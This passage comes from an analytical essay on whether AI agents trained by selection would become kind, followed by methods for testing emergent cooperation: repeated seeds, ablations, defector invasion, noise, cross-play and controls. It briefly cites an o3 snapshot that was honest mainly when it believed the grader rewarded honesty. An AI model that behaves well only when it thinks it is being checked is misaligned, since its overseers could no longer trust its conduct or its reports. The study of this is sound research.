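Ants, meerkats, marmosets and some birds in the crow family all raise young with helpers, though they are widely separated in the animal kingdom. This is good evidence that evolution can reach cooperation by more than one route, so cooperation may not be much of an accident. But Soares doubts that the result would be kindness, and most of these helpers assist relatives or members of their own group. The companion likewise argues that highly related creatures such as ants don't need a general sense of friendship, and notes that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. The repeated evolution of cooperation should therefore make a developer more hopeful about teamwork between agents than about how those agents will treat outsiders.

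A stronger reply is that contingent outcomes are not always hard to reach. English exists by historical accident, but almost any child who grows up among English speakers learns it. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI. In their summary, they say the most important difference from natural selection is that selection of AI is guided rather than blind, and they compare it to domestication. A breeder can aim for a docile animal that wild selection might never have produced.

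The comparison helps only as far as developers can recognise what they are selecting for. A breeder could easily have chosen Højmark and colleagues' later o3 snapshot for its honesty, although it was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded that. The companion does not claim that the goal is unreachable either. It says that researchers could probably make the problem more solvable with many decades and unlimited retries, but that neither is available. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many attempts developers will get, and whether they will recognise failures in time.

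Designers might also copy the mechanism behind kindness instead of the history that produced it, just as engineers learned from birds without evolving one. This would make much of Soares's argument about ancestry irrelevant, because a designer who knew how empathy works in the brain would not need to know why it evolved.

Yoshida and Man's homeostatic coupling is a small-scale attempt at this, and it shows that a designer can build concern for others into an agent. Some of their agents also used their own expressions to interpret a partner's, much as the companion thinks our ancestors did. This worked only because the agents were alike, which supports Soares's point that empathy is easier between similar minds.

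Finally, language models have already learned a great deal about human kindness before anyone places them in a simulated tribe, and they seem to pick up human prejudices too. The models tested in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* applied recognisable social norms, but nearly all of them also judged people differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested.

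This reply weakens the argument from ancestry, because human text contains much of what human history produced. It doesn't fully answer the companion's objection that predicting friendly behaviour does not require being friendly. A shared starting point also doesn't guarantee the same result, since different companies' models have moved in opposite directions across releases. Researchers could narrow the dispute by giving the same social training to a language model and a network that has never seen human text, then testing how both treat strangers who cannot reward them.

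### Tests to run before trusting an environment

The most direct test for contingency is to repeat the experiment with different random seeds. A seed sets the chance events in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of partners. If five out of five runs produce cooperation, the true success rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, because a process with that rate succeeds five times in a row about once in 20 attempts. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise this lower bound to 86 per cent. Willis and colleagues did 100 runs for each combination of game and group size.

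Researchers cannot make up for having few runs by adding agents to each one. Pilgrim and colleagues recorded 15,000 answers in their simulated markets but treated each run as one data point, because in eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

To find out which conditions matter, a designer can remove them one at a time. Weis and colleagues' learners, for example, ended up defecting when either the varied partners or the uncertainty about partners was removed. An environment with eight conditions requires nine versions, including the complete one. This method can miss conditions that substitute for each other. If repeated meetings and reputation are each enough to sustain cooperation, removing either alone will change nothing, and the designer may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing every pair as well adds 28 versions,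 for a total of 37, still far fewer than the 256 needed to test every combination.

A test of emergent cooperation should give defectors a fair chance to invade. One way is to freeze the trained agents and train a newcomer against them purely for its own reward. *Learning to Contest* (2026) did this with teams of six and reported the results for each seed. A lone free rider was the hardest to resist, while larger coalitions of defectors gained less because they left less cooperation to exploit. In environments that copy successful agents, the designer should also let selection run long after cooperation appears, because unconditional cooperators take time to spread by drift and make the population easier for defectors to invade. When *CoopEval* simulated selection without any support for cooperation, more cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out.

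Noise tests should cover several kinds of error at several strengths, because a training method that withstands one kind may fail under another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that teams that cooperated well also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. One training method held up better when there were errors in agents' actions, and two others when there were errors in their observations.

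Agents should also play with partners from other runs, as well as those they trained with. When win-stay, lose-shift plays tit-for-tat, both start by cooperating and continue until one makes a mistake. They then fall into a three-round cycle in which one exploits the other, both defect, and the second exploits the first. With b = 3 and c = 1, each averages two thirds of a point per round instead of 2, until another mistake breaks the cycle. Testing each agent only with copies of itself would not reveal this cycle.

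If the environment selects agents, the designer also needs a control that replaces them at random, at least as often as the real experiment does. Otherwise, changes from rewriting or mutation build up less in the control, and their effects are wrongly attributed to selection. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two agents per round in their control, compared with averages of 1.99 in the market that charged for tokens and 0.74 in the one that fined errors. For a single reinforcement learner, a comparable control shuffles the rewards between episodes so that they carry no information about the agent's behaviour. If cooperation still rises, the rewards for cooperating did not cause it.
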